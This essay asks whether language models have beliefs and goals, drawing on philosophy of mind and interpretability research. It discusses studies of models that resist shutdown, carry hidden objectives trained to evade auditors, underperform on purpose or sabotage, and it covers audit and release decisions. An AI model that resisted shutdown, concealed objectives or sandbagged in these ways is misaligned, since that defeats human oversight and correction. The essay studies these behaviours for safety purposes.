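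Dennett calls this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. The observer treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. A chess player who knows nothing about a computer's program can predict in this way that the computer won't take a knight if doing so would lose it a rook. For Dennett, any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and extensively "is in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

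If Dennett is right, waiting for a mechanism is pointless, although attributions can still be wrong. GPT-5 resisted shutdown in most of Palisade's runs, but in none after Palisade told it to allow the shutdown. Someone who had attributed a strong desire to survive would have predicted this badly, and Dennett could prefer to attribute a desire to finish the task and follow instructions simply because that predicts better. He could answer the charge of thinness by pointing out how much the attribution predicts, including behaviour in situations nobody has tried.

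Dennett takes the question of mechanism seriously. He imagines that astrology worked for some people. Everyone would want to know why, and astrologers might have no idea. Finding the mechanism inside a chess computer would likewise explain why attributing beliefs to it works, but the attributions would have been true before anyone looked inside.

He also warns against expecting the internal states to look like sentences. Language often forces people to state desires more exactly than they have them, as it would if a waiter asked a customer how many baked beans he wanted. This makes it tempting to think of beliefs and desires as sentences stored in the head. The warning seems even more relevant to language models, because most of their behaviour is producing text. A model may write that it wants to save its progress before shutdown without having an internal state with exactly that content.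 Failing to find such a state would not show that the model lacked the goal in Dennett's sense.

The main worry about this view is that things qualify too easily as having beliefs and goals. Dennett applies the strategy to thermostats, clams, apple trees that are "cautious about concluding that it is spring", and even lightning, which he describes as looking for the best way to the ground. His demand for a large number of successful predictions provides some basis for ranking these cases below a chess computer. It is less helpful for distinguishing two models that behave alike for different reasons, the case that most worries safety researchers.

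### Belief as a set of dispositions

*Dispositionalism vs Representationalism* (Schwitzgebel, 2016) defines belief by a broad pattern of dispositions. If you believe that your daughter is at school, you are disposed to go there if you want to meet her, to feel surprise if you find her at home, and to infer that her favourite backpack is probably at the school too. A believer need not have all of these dispositions, and each holds only if nothing interferes. On this account, it makes no direct difference whether the believer's head contains a neural network, sentences in an inner language or "a billion little homunculi". *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* (2012) extends the account to desires and intentions, so it also covers goals.

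The rival view, representationalism, holds that to believe something is to have a representation with the right content stored in the right way. Schwitzgebel asks which representation that would be. A parent who believes that their daughter, Kate, is at school today also believes that she is at JFK Elementary, that Kate is at JFK Elementary now, and that Kate is in Ms. Salinas's class. The parent might store all of these separately, or store one and derive the rest, and it is hard to see how anyone could tell which. In a later paper, *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, Schwitzgebel accuses representationalists of "reifying a cartoon sketch of the mind".

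Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) defend a representational theory of belief in *Against dispositionalism*. They want cognitive science to determine what role a belief plays, whereas Schwitzgebel starts from what ordinary people consider typical of a believer. This is close to the disagreement over whether geneticists should define genes by what breeders can observe or by what chemists find.

Dispositionalists handle mixed evidence differently. One reader asked Schwitzgebel about a religious mother who says that her gay child is going to hell but does not plead or worry as a caring mother would if she sincerely thought so. Schwitzgebel answered that such a person is in between, and that it is not quite accurate to say either that she believes it or that she doesn't. Chalmers suggests treating language models similarly when their verdicts depend on how people prompt them.

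The model that Slocum and colleagues trained on the inverse cube law fits this description, because it relied on the law in one task and called it false in another. If a not-yet realist suspends judgement about whether the model believes the law, that implies there is an answer still to find. A dispositionalist would say the tests already show that the model partly believes it. On this view, more tests could fill in the profile, but finding a stored representation would not show that the model fully believes the law.

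Schwitzgebel would probably not accept that "belief" is thin, because the profile of dispositions is rich and familiar. But his position on the architecture behind it is much like Martens's. He calls it "premature to commit to a thoroughly representationalist picture", and says he would abandon dispositionalism if scientists found a structure that people have when, and only when, they believe that their daughter is at school. This concession is hard to reconcile with his argument that aliens who acted and felt as we do would have beliefs even if their internal architecture were quite different from ours. If that is right, a discovery about human architecture should not change what belief is.

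Schwitzgebel's profile for belief includes dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as feeling surprise, and nobody knows whether a language model has such experiences. Suspending judgment about whether it has beliefs would then be reasonable, because of uncertainty about consciousness rather than about mechanisms. Chalmers notes that Schwitzgebel has offered a modified notion, "belief*", to avoid the question of consciousness.

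### Looking for attitudes inside

Propositional attitudes are states such as believing, wanting or supposing that something is the case. Chalmers wants researchers to identify a system's attitudes from its internal workings as well as its behaviour, which he calls propositional interpretability. His long-term aim is a "thought log", an automatic record of an AI system's most important attitudes over time. For example, the log would record that a chess program has the goal of winning, that it judges with 80% confidence that moving its queen to f8 will win, and that it therefore adopts the goal of making that move.

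Philosophers had imagined a similar project for people. In the 1970s Donald Davidson asked how an interpreter could work out a stranger's beliefs, desires and meanings from behaviour alone. David Lewis gave the interpreter every physical fact about a man called Karl. He did not regard this as a practical task, since nobody has such knowledge of a human brain. Researchers can record almost all the corresponding facts about a neural network, including every weight and activation, but they still need a way to infer beliefs and desires from them.

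Chalmers describes two conditions for representation that most philosophical theories use. Under the information condition, a state represents cats if it is active when cats are present. Under the use condition, a state represents cats if it leads the system to act in ways directed at cats. Neither seems to be enough alone. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the problem with the information condition by imagining someone throwing the block letters of a word into a pond. With good enough instruments, an observer could work out the word from the ripples, but the pond does not represent the word. They also require that the system be able to get things wrong, since a state that could never misrepresent anything would not be a representation.

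These conditions give Chalmers a partial answer to the thinness argument, because they specify more about a belief about cats than "whatever makes the system talk about cats". He also expects the everyday categories to change as researchers learn more, and proposes engineering new ones where "belief" and "desire" are too crude. He is therefore a realist about attitudes in a broad sense, and thinks that some such notion is "here to stay". His programme would be compatible with suspending judgement about any particular attitude in a given network until there is evidence.

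A researcher can train a truth probe because people already know which sentences are true. Training a goal probe the same way would require cases where people already know the model's goal, and Chalmers points out that this independent information is usually missing.

### Networks that would have no beliefs

Ramsey and colleagues thought the search might fail for a deeper reason. They trained a small network, Network A, to judge whether sixteen sentences, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs", were true. It had sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit, with 73 adjustable numbers in all. After training, its output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. It also judged some new sentences correctly, accepting "Cats have legs" and rejecting "Cats have scales".

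The network had stored the information that dogs have fur, but no part of it stored only that. Each sentence depended on many weights, and almost every weight helped with many sentences. Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many places, and none of the differences corresponded to the added sentence. They concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the belief that dogs have fur played a part in a particular answer. If human memory works like this too, nothing in people's heads fits the ordinary conception of belief, and beliefs do not exist, a view called eliminativism.

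Ramsey and colleagues argued that if such networks turned out to be good models of the mind, people would have good reason to deny that there are beliefs, and merely suspending judgment would be too weak. They said it was too early to tell whether the networks were good models. They would probably reject the thinness argument, because they think the ordinary concept of belief has enough content to be false, as the concept of phlogiston did.

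Ramsey and colleagues admit that it is a judgement call whether discovering a false assumption about a thing shows that the thing doesn't exist or only corrects people's idea of it. Copernicus showed that earlier astronomers were badly wrong about the planets, but not that there were no planets. The philosopher William Lycan treated belief the same way. He expected the word to refer to some inner state that carries information, even if that state had only a few of the properties people usually attribute to beliefs. Ramsey and colleagues objected that, by this standard, phlogiston would count as real too.

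They count genes among the things that later science preserved, in this case by identifying them with stretches of DNA, but they note that the case is controversial. If "belief" survives the way "gene" did, it may end up covering several kinds of state.

### Distributed storage that still has separate parts

Critics had suggested that networks might store sentences separately in a way that was hard to see. Even if a word processor scatters the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, someone who knows the system can erase that sentence without changing the rest. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that finding such a scheme in a network would seriously undermine their argument, but thought it was up to the critics to show that one was likely.

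Interpretability researchers have since found something of this kind. Williams and colleagues describe the hypothesis that networks represent features as directions among their activations, with each direction spread over many artificial neurons. Two neurons are enough to show how this can work. Suppose that one feature adds equally to both neurons, and another adds to the first neuron and subtracts from the second. If the features have strengths 3 and 2, the activations are

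$$3\,(1,1)+2\,(1,-1)=(5,1)$$

Both neurons carry both features, so a researcher who inspected only one neuron would see the features mixed together. But half the sum of the activations is 3 and half the difference is 2, so the researcher can recover each feature's strength exactly from the two neurons. Changing the activations to $(3,3)$ removes the second feature and leaves the first untouched. A large network can have more features than neurons if the features' directions are nearly at right angles, though the features then interfere slightly with each other.

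Information can be spread across every neuron and still be separable. Work on Othello, a board game played with black and white discs, supports this for states that are active at a given moment. As Chalmers recounts, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the game, then trained probes to read which disc was on each square. When they changed the activations for one square from black to white, the network made moves that suited the altered board. The plans in the Sokoban networks are another example. It does make sense to ask whether such a state affected a particular move, and researchers can answer the question by experiment.

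Suppose Alice went to the office because she wanted to talk to her assistant. If someone removed that wish, she might still go, because her wish to send e-mail would cause the trip instead. An experimenter who only removed states one at a time could wrongly conclude that the first wish had no effect. Researchers would also have to observe which states were active during the original decision.

The argument holds up better for standing beliefs. Ramsey and colleagues had already considered identifying beliefs with patterns of activation, and objected that activations are temporary. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, but a network has only one overall pattern of activation at a time. They also rejected identifying a belief with a disposition to produce the pattern, because they saw no way for one such disposition to play a part in a piece of reasoning while another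 did not.

The best evidence about standing beliefs comes from attempts to change one fact in a model's weights. Chalmers describes how Meng and colleagues (2022) changed the location of the Eiffel Tower. They disrupted a model's activations for the words "The Eiffel Tower" so that it no longer answered "Paris", then restored the original activations at different layers to see which ones brought the answer back. Apart from the last layer, restoring a middle layer had the most effect. After they edited the weights there, the model said the tower was in Rome and advised people who wanted to see it to fly there.

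But when other researchers gave an edited model the words "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". It had acquired something less general than the belief a person would have. Training on documents produces more robust changes, but it can also shift how a model represents unrelated facts, so the result is not much like Henry forgetting only where the keys are. These results are compatible with a weaker form of eliminativism, according to which networks have many separable active states but few separate standing beliefs.

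Much of what researchers have found also falls short of whole beliefs. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to represent a model's activations using a few features from a very large set. In 2024, Anthropic used one with 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet and found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers amplified it, the model's answers kept returning to the bridge. The feature represents a concept, which is compatible with almost any belief about the bridge. Jiahai Feng and colleagues came closer to whole beliefs in 2024 by reading off which name a model had linked to which country, as in "Greg lives in Italy", but their method covered only a few types of fact chosen in advance.

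### Goals as causes or as descriptions

The dispute about goals grew out of an argument over scheming. Some people infer that training is likely to produce schemers because many goals could lead a system to behave well in training as a cover, while relatively few would make it behave well sincerely. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would predict that networks only memorise their training data. Hardly any of the functions that fit 992 addition problems give correct answers to the other 100 million or so, yet networks trained on the 992 learn to add new numbers.

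A defender could answer that goals are special because they come first and cause the behaviour. Belrose and Pope call this view goal realism. In its clearest form, the system has a "goal slot" and a separate engine for achieving whatever the slot contains, so changing the contents would immediately redirect the whole system. They prefer goal reductionism, which holds that a network learns many habits that different situations trigger, and that people later describe some of these habits as pursuing a goal. Belrose has since said that this was a fallback argument, and that their main objection is to treating every possible goal as equally likely.

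They doubt that training would produce a goal slot, because a planner that can pursue any goal has to keep a lot of information that is useless for its current one. The Sokoban network supports this view, since its target squares are built into the way its search begins.

They also argue that an internal objective might not be the system's goal even if researchers found one. Imagine a hospital system in which a language model writes $N$ possible plans and a classifier estimates the chance $c(p)$ that plan $p$ will lead to a malpractice lawsuit. The system chooses

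$$p^{*}=\underset{p\in\{p_1,\dots,p_N\}}{\arg\min}\;c(p)$$

With a small $N$, its behaviour would depend mostly on the kinds of plan the language model tends to write. With an enormous $N$, it would find plans that exploit the classifier's mistakes, such as telling staff to clean the operating room constantly and never operate. Belrose and Pope do not expect it to blackmail the administrators into cancelling surgery, as a cunning agent determined to avoid lawsuits might.

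The example is a good warning against inferring a goal from a component's label. The component still matters, since anyone who wanted to know why the hospital had stopped operating would need to find the classifier. A scientific realist about goals also need not believe that a goal has its own dedicated component, because a goal could be a real cause of behaviour while being encoded in weights that also serve other functions.

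Goal reductionists such as Belrose and Pope would see no point in suspending judgement about a hidden goal if "goal" only describes behaviour. If it means a slot, they would find suspension too weak, because they think networks are unlikely to have slots. They would share Martens's suspicion of thin terms, since they think calling some internal part an "objective" invites people to imagine that the system wants things. A believer in goal slots could reply that the idea of a slot is not thin, because it can be tested by replacing the slot's contents and seeing whether the system pursues the new goal with all its old skill. Until someone does this, suspending judgement about slots is the right attitude.

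Belrose and Pope's most general argument is that a system's goal cannot change unless its behaviour would change in some possible situation. They take this as a sign that behaviour is more basic, though they admit in a note that a reductionist could instead identify goals with states of the brain. The argument also depends on what the system would do in situations that may never arise, and this can depend on its internal structure, just as a glass that never breaks is still fragile because of how its molecules hold together.

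The CoinRun agent shows why this matters in practice, because its training runs could not have revealed that it would keep moving right when the coin was elsewhere. A reader of the essay pointed out that placing the coin at random in a couple of percent of training levels fixed the problem. This gives some support to the view that training data largely determines what a network will do, but the designers had to know which situation to add. When designers don't know that, an internal mechanism may be the best available evidence of how the system would behave. Dennett, Schwitzgebel and the goal reductionists can all accept that evidence, though none of them thinks it is required before attributing a belief or goal.

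## How trained networks differ from organisms

Geneticists needed half a century to learn what genes were made of. A neural network's developers, by contrast, have a complete list of its weights and can record every activation. They can also copy the network, alter it, or train a new one to specification. If this makes networks much easier to study than flies, the early history of the gene may be a poor reason to withhold judgment about a network's goals. But networks also pose problems that organisms do not. Each new model may work differently from the last, models learn from what people write about AI, and companies have to decide whether to release a model before anyone fully understands it.

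### Reading every number

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call the study of networks a "strange science", in which measurements are exact and experiments repeat perfectly. They compare the researcher to a physicist who could see every particle with the naked eye and move each atom at will. Yet researchers still don't understand the network as a whole. Nobody can read off from the weights which variables the network computes with. The paper calls these variables features, and says that researchers have to posit them and then look for them, as physicists did with subatomic particles.

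They illustrate the problem with what they call the straightforward explanation, in which a researcher writes out every multiplication and addition that leads from a given input to the output. This complete record proves that the network gives that output for that input. For a language model, it would run to billions of steps, and nothing in it would indicate whether any of them amounted to wanting something.

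Researchers know what a network is made of but lack a description of it, whereas Morgan did not know what genes were made of. This slightly weakens the case for suspending judgement. Nobody knows even what type of thing dark matter is, but a network's goal, if anything inside the network realises it, must be some arrangement of weights and activations. Still, knowing this is about as informative as knowing in 1916 that genes were somewhere on the chromosomes. The arrangement could be a stored target, many separate habits or a role that certain texts trigger, and these would lead to different behaviour in new situations.

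Full access doesn't guarantee a single correct description either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. One network computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits in it, meaning parts that give perfectly correct answers without the rest of the network. Each circuit could be interpreted as a set of logical operations in about 536 ways on average. When they instead started from an algorithm and looked for places in the network that could be carrying it out, they found 159 exact matches.

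An invented network shows how two explanations can both fit. It has inputs $A$ and $B$, each 0 or 1, and four neurons:

$$h_1=\max(0,A-B),\quad h_2=\max(0,B-A),\quad h_3=A+B,\quad h_4=\max(0,A+B-1)$$

Its output is

$$y=\tfrac12(h_1+h_2)+\tfrac12(h_3-2h_4)$$

and any value above ¼ counts as "yes". The output is 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise. If a researcher deletes $h_3$ and $h_4$, the 1 becomes ½, but every answer is still right. The remaining circuit detects $A$ without $B$, or $B$ without $A$. If the researcher deletes $h_1$ and $h_2$ instead, every answer is again right, but this circuit detects whether at least one input is on and then cancels the case where both are. Two researchers could each publish a perfect explanation and disagree about what the network does.

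They could settle this by describing all four neurons and saying that each route supplies half of the output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standard would call for this, because it requires an explanation to match the network's activations at every layer as well as its outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the ideal explanation of this kind is unique. But the complete record of multiplications also matches every layer, so matching alone isn't enough to make a description the right one. They accept that the best explanation depends partly on how much precision someone needs and what they want to use the explanation for.

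The XOR result is therefore less worrying for a realist than the rival accounts of dark matter. Several descriptions of one network can all be true, much as cistrons and recons were both real divisions of the same DNA. It is more worrying if a model's behavior can be explained either by a stored goal or by habits, because both explanations might fit every test so far but predict different behavior in a new situation. Nobody knows how common this is in large models. The conditions that produce several equivalent circuits are still poorly understood even in small networks, according to *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*.

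Ayonrinde and Jaburi think researchers should already be realists about features. They adapt the no-miracles argument, which holds that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were far from true. Networks predict new data very well, so their internal states probably correspond to real structure in the world. The same reasoning applies to a researcher's explanation of the network. If the explanation correctly predicts the activations at every layer and remains accurate when researchers intervene, its being wrong would be a strange coincidence.

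The argument about explanations is good when the tests are as demanding as those for the Sokoban plans. The argument about networks establishes much less. It gives us reason to think that a successful model represents something about the world, but leaves open whether the model has a goal. Delbrück's model of the gene also made several correct predictions.

### Copies and single changes

Beadle (1955) explained in *Gene Structure and Gene Function* that geneticists could infer that a gene existed only if it came in two forms with visibly different effects. Maize kernels need the gene $R$ to make a purple pigment, and geneticists know this because some plants carry the form $r$ and their kernels lack the pigment. If every plant had carried $R$, no cross could have revealed the gene. Stadler had to wait for rare mutations to supply such differences, and then compare plants that were alike in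 every other respect.

A researcher with access to a model's weights can copy the model, change one number in the copy and give both the same prompt. The researcher knows exactly what changed, whereas this was often unclear with Stadler's X-ray mutants. Unlike a psychologist studying a person, the researcher can also put the model back into exactly the same state, for instance just after it has received a shutdown message, and run it a thousand times from there.

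Someone can know which numbers in a network changed and still misread what the change meant. In the invented XOR network, deleting $h_3$ and $h_4$ leaves every answer right, so someone who tried only this would conclude that the two neurons did nothing, although they were supplying half of the output. A large change can also put a network into a state it would never reach by itself.

Even so, because networks can be copied, it is harder to justify suspending judgement about them for long. Physicists may wait decades for a detector that can tell WIMPs from axions, but someone who suspends judgement about a state in a network can often name an experiment that would help decide the matter, and anyone with the weights could run it this month. They would first have to find a candidate state to change, which is usually the hard part. Outsiders have less opportunity to run such experiments, because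 many companies keep the weights of their best models private.

### Planting an objective

Morgan had to work with whatever mutants turned up, but engineers can train a flaw into a model on purpose. They call the result a model organism, borrowing the term geneticists use for flies and maize.

At Anthropic in 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective of this kind and trained it to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes the objective as reward hacking, which means earning a high score in ways the designers did not intend. Marks and colleagues asked four teams to find the objective using auditing tools, and three did. In a similar exercise by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, the models' written output alone was not enough to identify those that underperformed on purpose.

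The organisers could mark the teams' answers because they knew what they had tried to plant. Chalmers says researchers usually lack this kind of independent information when they look for goals. But the information is about the training. A team that answers "this model exploits the way people score it" is right whether the model contains a single stored objective or hundreds of habits that each happen to raise its score. The result is therefore good evidence that training left a disposition that people could discover despite attempts to hide it, but much weaker evidence about what kind of state produced that disposition.

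Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger collection of models that helps show how much we can learn about a model from knowing its training. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and growing ever more defensive about the dignity of inanimate objects. They trained each behaviour into copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B in two ways. Some copies were trained on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which a model had shown it. The researchers then trained every copy not to confess, either mildly, with examples of good concealment, or more strictly, by also penalising confessions. This gave them 56 models.

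An automated investigator running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. Averaged over all the tools it could use, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on models trained on documents and given mild concealment training, and in 22.2% on models trained on conversations and given strict concealment training. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours, so a developer who knows only which behaviour they planted can't tell how easy it will be to find, let alone what state produces it.

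Some of this gap may have nothing to do with goals. The most successful tool had a model continue many openings of plain text. With this tool, the investigator succeeded in 86.6% of attempts on the easiest group of models, quite possibly because these models had trained on documents and were reproducing their contents. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. When the investigator made it write the user's side of a conversation, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. This was a clue about the training data, so the investigator still had to check how the model treated people from different companies.

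Tools that read or change a model's activations raised the investigator's success rate on the easiest group from 40.2% to 46.9%, but slightly lowered it on models with the strict concealment training. One tool pushed the activations in a direction meant to make a model honest. The models then often reported faults they didn't have, and the overall success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%. This should discourage researchers who hope to discover a model's goals by making it honest and asking.

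Prior suspicions could also mislead the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues let it read transcripts from a tool called Petri, whose standard scenarios mostly concern high-stakes sabotage. It then asked many questions about ideas from the transcripts, including self-preservation, which it almost never raised otherwise and which was not one of the 14 planted behaviours. It did slightly worse overall.

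A more basic difficulty is saying what the training produced. The researchers trained all 56 models to play "PRISM-4", an imaginary model from an imaginary company, and a prompt assigned this role during the tests. In their description of one behaviour, the model "secretly wants user to become attached". A model could learn to act this way by acquiring a want, or by learning what PRISM-4 is like and playing the part. The people who wrote the training data know what they intended, but that doesn't tell them which of these happened. Researchers who implant false facts face a similar question about belief.

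Results from planted objectives may also be poor guides to objectives that arise by accident. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites a 2026 study in which the results of interpretability methods depended strongly and unpredictably on how researchers had trained the models with planted objectives. It also describes work by Julian Minder and colleagues, who found that narrow retraining leaves readable traces in a model's activations, which help auditors identify the purpose of the retraining. A goal that developed gradually over the whole of training might leave no such trace. Sheshadri and colleagues give the same warning about their own models.

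In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported that an automated auditor found seven of ten planted behaviours. They knew it had missed three because they had planted all ten. Nobody knows how many problems an ordinary model has, so nobody can count the ones an auditor misses.

### One model's goal and the next model's

Beadle thought it reasonable to assume that the hereditary material was basically similar in all living things, from peas and flies to bacteria and viruses. This is why Benzer could learn about genes in general from a virus. A good description of the gene in one species helped biologists understand it in every other.

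Researchers can't assume the same about goals in networks. Training usually starts from random weights, so even two networks with the same design and data end up with different weights. They may still learn the same method, as separately trained Sokoban networks did for extending plans. But the language models that Ma and Rui tested relied on activations in different places for their rhymes.

It isn't clear what it would take for two models to have the same internal goal. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, study how to tell whether two models share an interpretation. They point out that the field has no precise notion of what makes an interpretation valid.

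Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention the hypothesis that networks represent things in increasingly similar ways as they become larger and predict better, which would make the problem easier. They suggest this may happen because the networks are all learning the structure of the same world. If they are right, a method for reading one model's beliefs about cities has a good chance of working on another model. Learning about the same world is less likely to make goals converge, since two networks could contain the same accurate map of a maze and head for different squares.

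Suppose researchers find a state in one model that makes it avoid shutdown, trace how the state works, and redirect the model by changing it. They should then take talk of that model's goal literally. The finding gives them a good idea of where to look in the next model, but how far they can rely on it depends on how closely the two models are related. A version with a little extra training shares nearly all of its weights with the original, while a new model with a different design may share none. Suspension is therefore harder to end for networks than it was for genes, because part of the work has to start again with each new model.

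Because of this variety, a claim such as "language models want to avoid shutdown" needs evidence from more than one model, preferably more than one family of models. The variety is no evidence that goals are unreal. Breeders are right to call a trait dominant even though many different molecular arrangements can make it so.

### Models that learn from writing about AI

What people write about AI may affect the language models that learn from it, whereas Mendel's paper had no effect on peas. The models' training text includes science fiction about murderous computers and reports of models that resisted shutdown. Some researchers worry about "self-fulfilling misalignment", in which a model behaves badly because its training text describes AI systems that do.

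To test this, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and varied only the text about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on web text with most of the material about AI removed. The other two had ordinary text with about 1% invented documents added, in which AI systems in difficult situations behaved badly for one model and well for the other. They then gave each model 4,174 questions with two possible answers. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can either follow its developers' goals or secretly make the successor loyal to its own.

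| Training text | Bad choices, on questions matched to the invented documents | Bad choices, on questions from a textbook |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Text about AI clearly affected the answers. The good examples had a large effect, which carried over to textbook questions that none of the invented documents covered. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. The model with extra bad examples scored about 50%, which is what random guessing would give, and on the textbook questions it did no worse than the ordinary model.

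Some of the difference remained after the later training that turns such a model into an assistant. When the prompt asked for good behaviour, the ordinary model made the bad choice 34% of the time, and the model trained with good examples did so 9% of the time. Surprisingly, the model trained with extra bad examples now did better than the ordinary one. According to the forum post on *Alignment Pretraining*, further training on harmless material partly undid the effect of the assistant training, moving the models back toward their earlier rates.

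These questions measure what a model predicts an AI assistant would choose, which may differ from what the model does when given a task. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), Tomek Korbak and colleagues tested this with a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. They trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about well-behaved AI, another on the same number about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. They then trained all three to reason about mathematics and code.

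On the multiple-choice questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, though the gaps between them were smaller than in the earlier study. In ordinary conversations, the two copies trained on the documents usually did about equally well, and at least as well as the one that was not. One possible explanation is that any text on the subject, good or bad, makes the issue more prominent for the model. When the models acted as agents, for example on coding problems they could solve only by cheating, OpenAI found no significant difference overall. The team describes these results as early and says it may have used too few documents.

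So we have good evidence that writing about AI can change how a model answers questions about AI, but little evidence so far that it changes what a capable agent does. Even the limited effect can make a claim about models' goals or beliefs look better supported than it is, a problem geneticists never had when they counted flies. If researchers announced that models want to survive, and later models trained on the announcement and then talked more about survival, the new behaviour would look like confirmation but would partly be an effect of the claim.

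The case for suspending judgment is therefore stronger when the evidence is what a model writes about itself or chooses in a familiar kind of test story, because that is where it could most easily be reproducing a character from its training text. Evidence from inside the network helps somewhat, since researchers can check whether the state they found is active only in stories about AI or also in unrelated work. This check doesn't fully settle the question, because a model could also learn a real and lasting goal from a story. In that case, the attribution would have been false when people first made it and true later.

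### Deciding before the evidence is in

Physicists could take another fifty years to identify dark matter without anything terrible happening, but a company that has finished training a model has to decide within weeks or months whether to release it. Someone could argue that this leaves no time for not-yet realism. If the model does have a goal of its own, it may cause serious harm while researchers debate what "goal" means. The company also has a financial interest in treating "we can't say that it has a goal" as "it has no goal". It would lose some sales over a false alarm, but a missed warning could do far more harm to other people.

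The reply is that people can take precautions without being realists. A town can evacuate before geologists agree on what is making a volcano rumble. What matters for release is the chance of harm, and a company can estimate this without choosing one explanation of the model's behaviour. If $E_1, E_2, \dots$ are the possible explanations, then

$$P(\text{harm})=\sum_i P(E_i)\,P(\text{harm}\mid E_i)$$

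Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company weighs the four explanations of shutdown resistance and gives a 10% chance to a drive to survive, 40% to a drive to finish tasks, 30% to a role and 20% to misread instructions. It puts the chance of serious harm at 20% under a survival drive, 5% under a drive to finish tasks or a role, and 1% under misread instructions. The overall chance of serious harm is then 5.7%. If a sceptic persuades the company that there is no survival drive, and it moves that 10% to misread instructions, the overall chance is still 3.8%. A company that will accept a risk of at most 1% should hold the model back in both cases.

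A critic could object that if the company suspends judgement, it can't justify these numbers. If "the model has a drive to survive" has too little content to believe or deny, it is hard to see how anyone could give it a probability of 10%. A not-yet realist can answer by giving each explanation enough content to use, for example by defining a survival drive as a state that would make the model resist shutdown even after finishing its work. Using this working definition for a particular decision doesn't commit anyone to believing that such a state exists.

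The chances of harm under each explanation are harder to estimate, because they concern untested situations where behaviour depends on internal workings that researchers don't yet understand. The company's estimates will be rough, and it will be tempted to choose low ones. The best protection is to make the company show that the risk is low before release, so that ignorance about the model's goals counts against releasing it. Not-yet realism is compatible with this rule and does not support the opposite one.

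Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that what counts as sufficient evidence depends partly on what is at stake, and that interpretability should resemble climate science or public health in this respect more than theoretical physics. A rough explanation may be enough for someone who only wants to monitor or steer a model, while a guarantee of safety would need a much more precise one. Méloux and colleagues consider whether an explanation has to be unique, or whether it is enough that people can use it to predict and control a network.

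Audits before release can already catch a saboteur without settling what a goal is or whether the model has one stored. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's audit procedure on five models. Three had been trained to sabotage the company but not to hide it, and two were harmless. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model.

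But the sample is very small. By the same calculation as for the shutdown tests, an audit that catches only 37% of saboteurs would still catch three out of three about 5% of the time, since $0.37^3\approx0.05$. Treutlein and colleagues limit their conclusion to models that sabotage openly. The results with strict concealment training suggest that a saboteur that concealed its behaviour would be harder to catch.

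Precaution also has limits when a company has to choose a remedy. Monitoring a model and keeping the ability to switch it off make sense under all four explanations. Clearer instructions will help if the model misread the original ones, but may do little about a drive to survive. Some remedies could make things worse. When Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess, the models confessed far less but still showed the planted behaviours. A company that mistook the confessions for the problem would have removed its best warning of those behaviours.

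Precautions have drawbacks too. If a model resisted shutdown only because its instructions were unclear, a company that holds it back for a year has deprived people of something useful when it could have rewritten a sentence. Experiments to find out whether the model misread its instructions or has a drive to avoid shutdown are a smaller burden than such a delay, so a company that suspends judgement about its model's goals has good reason to start them well before release.
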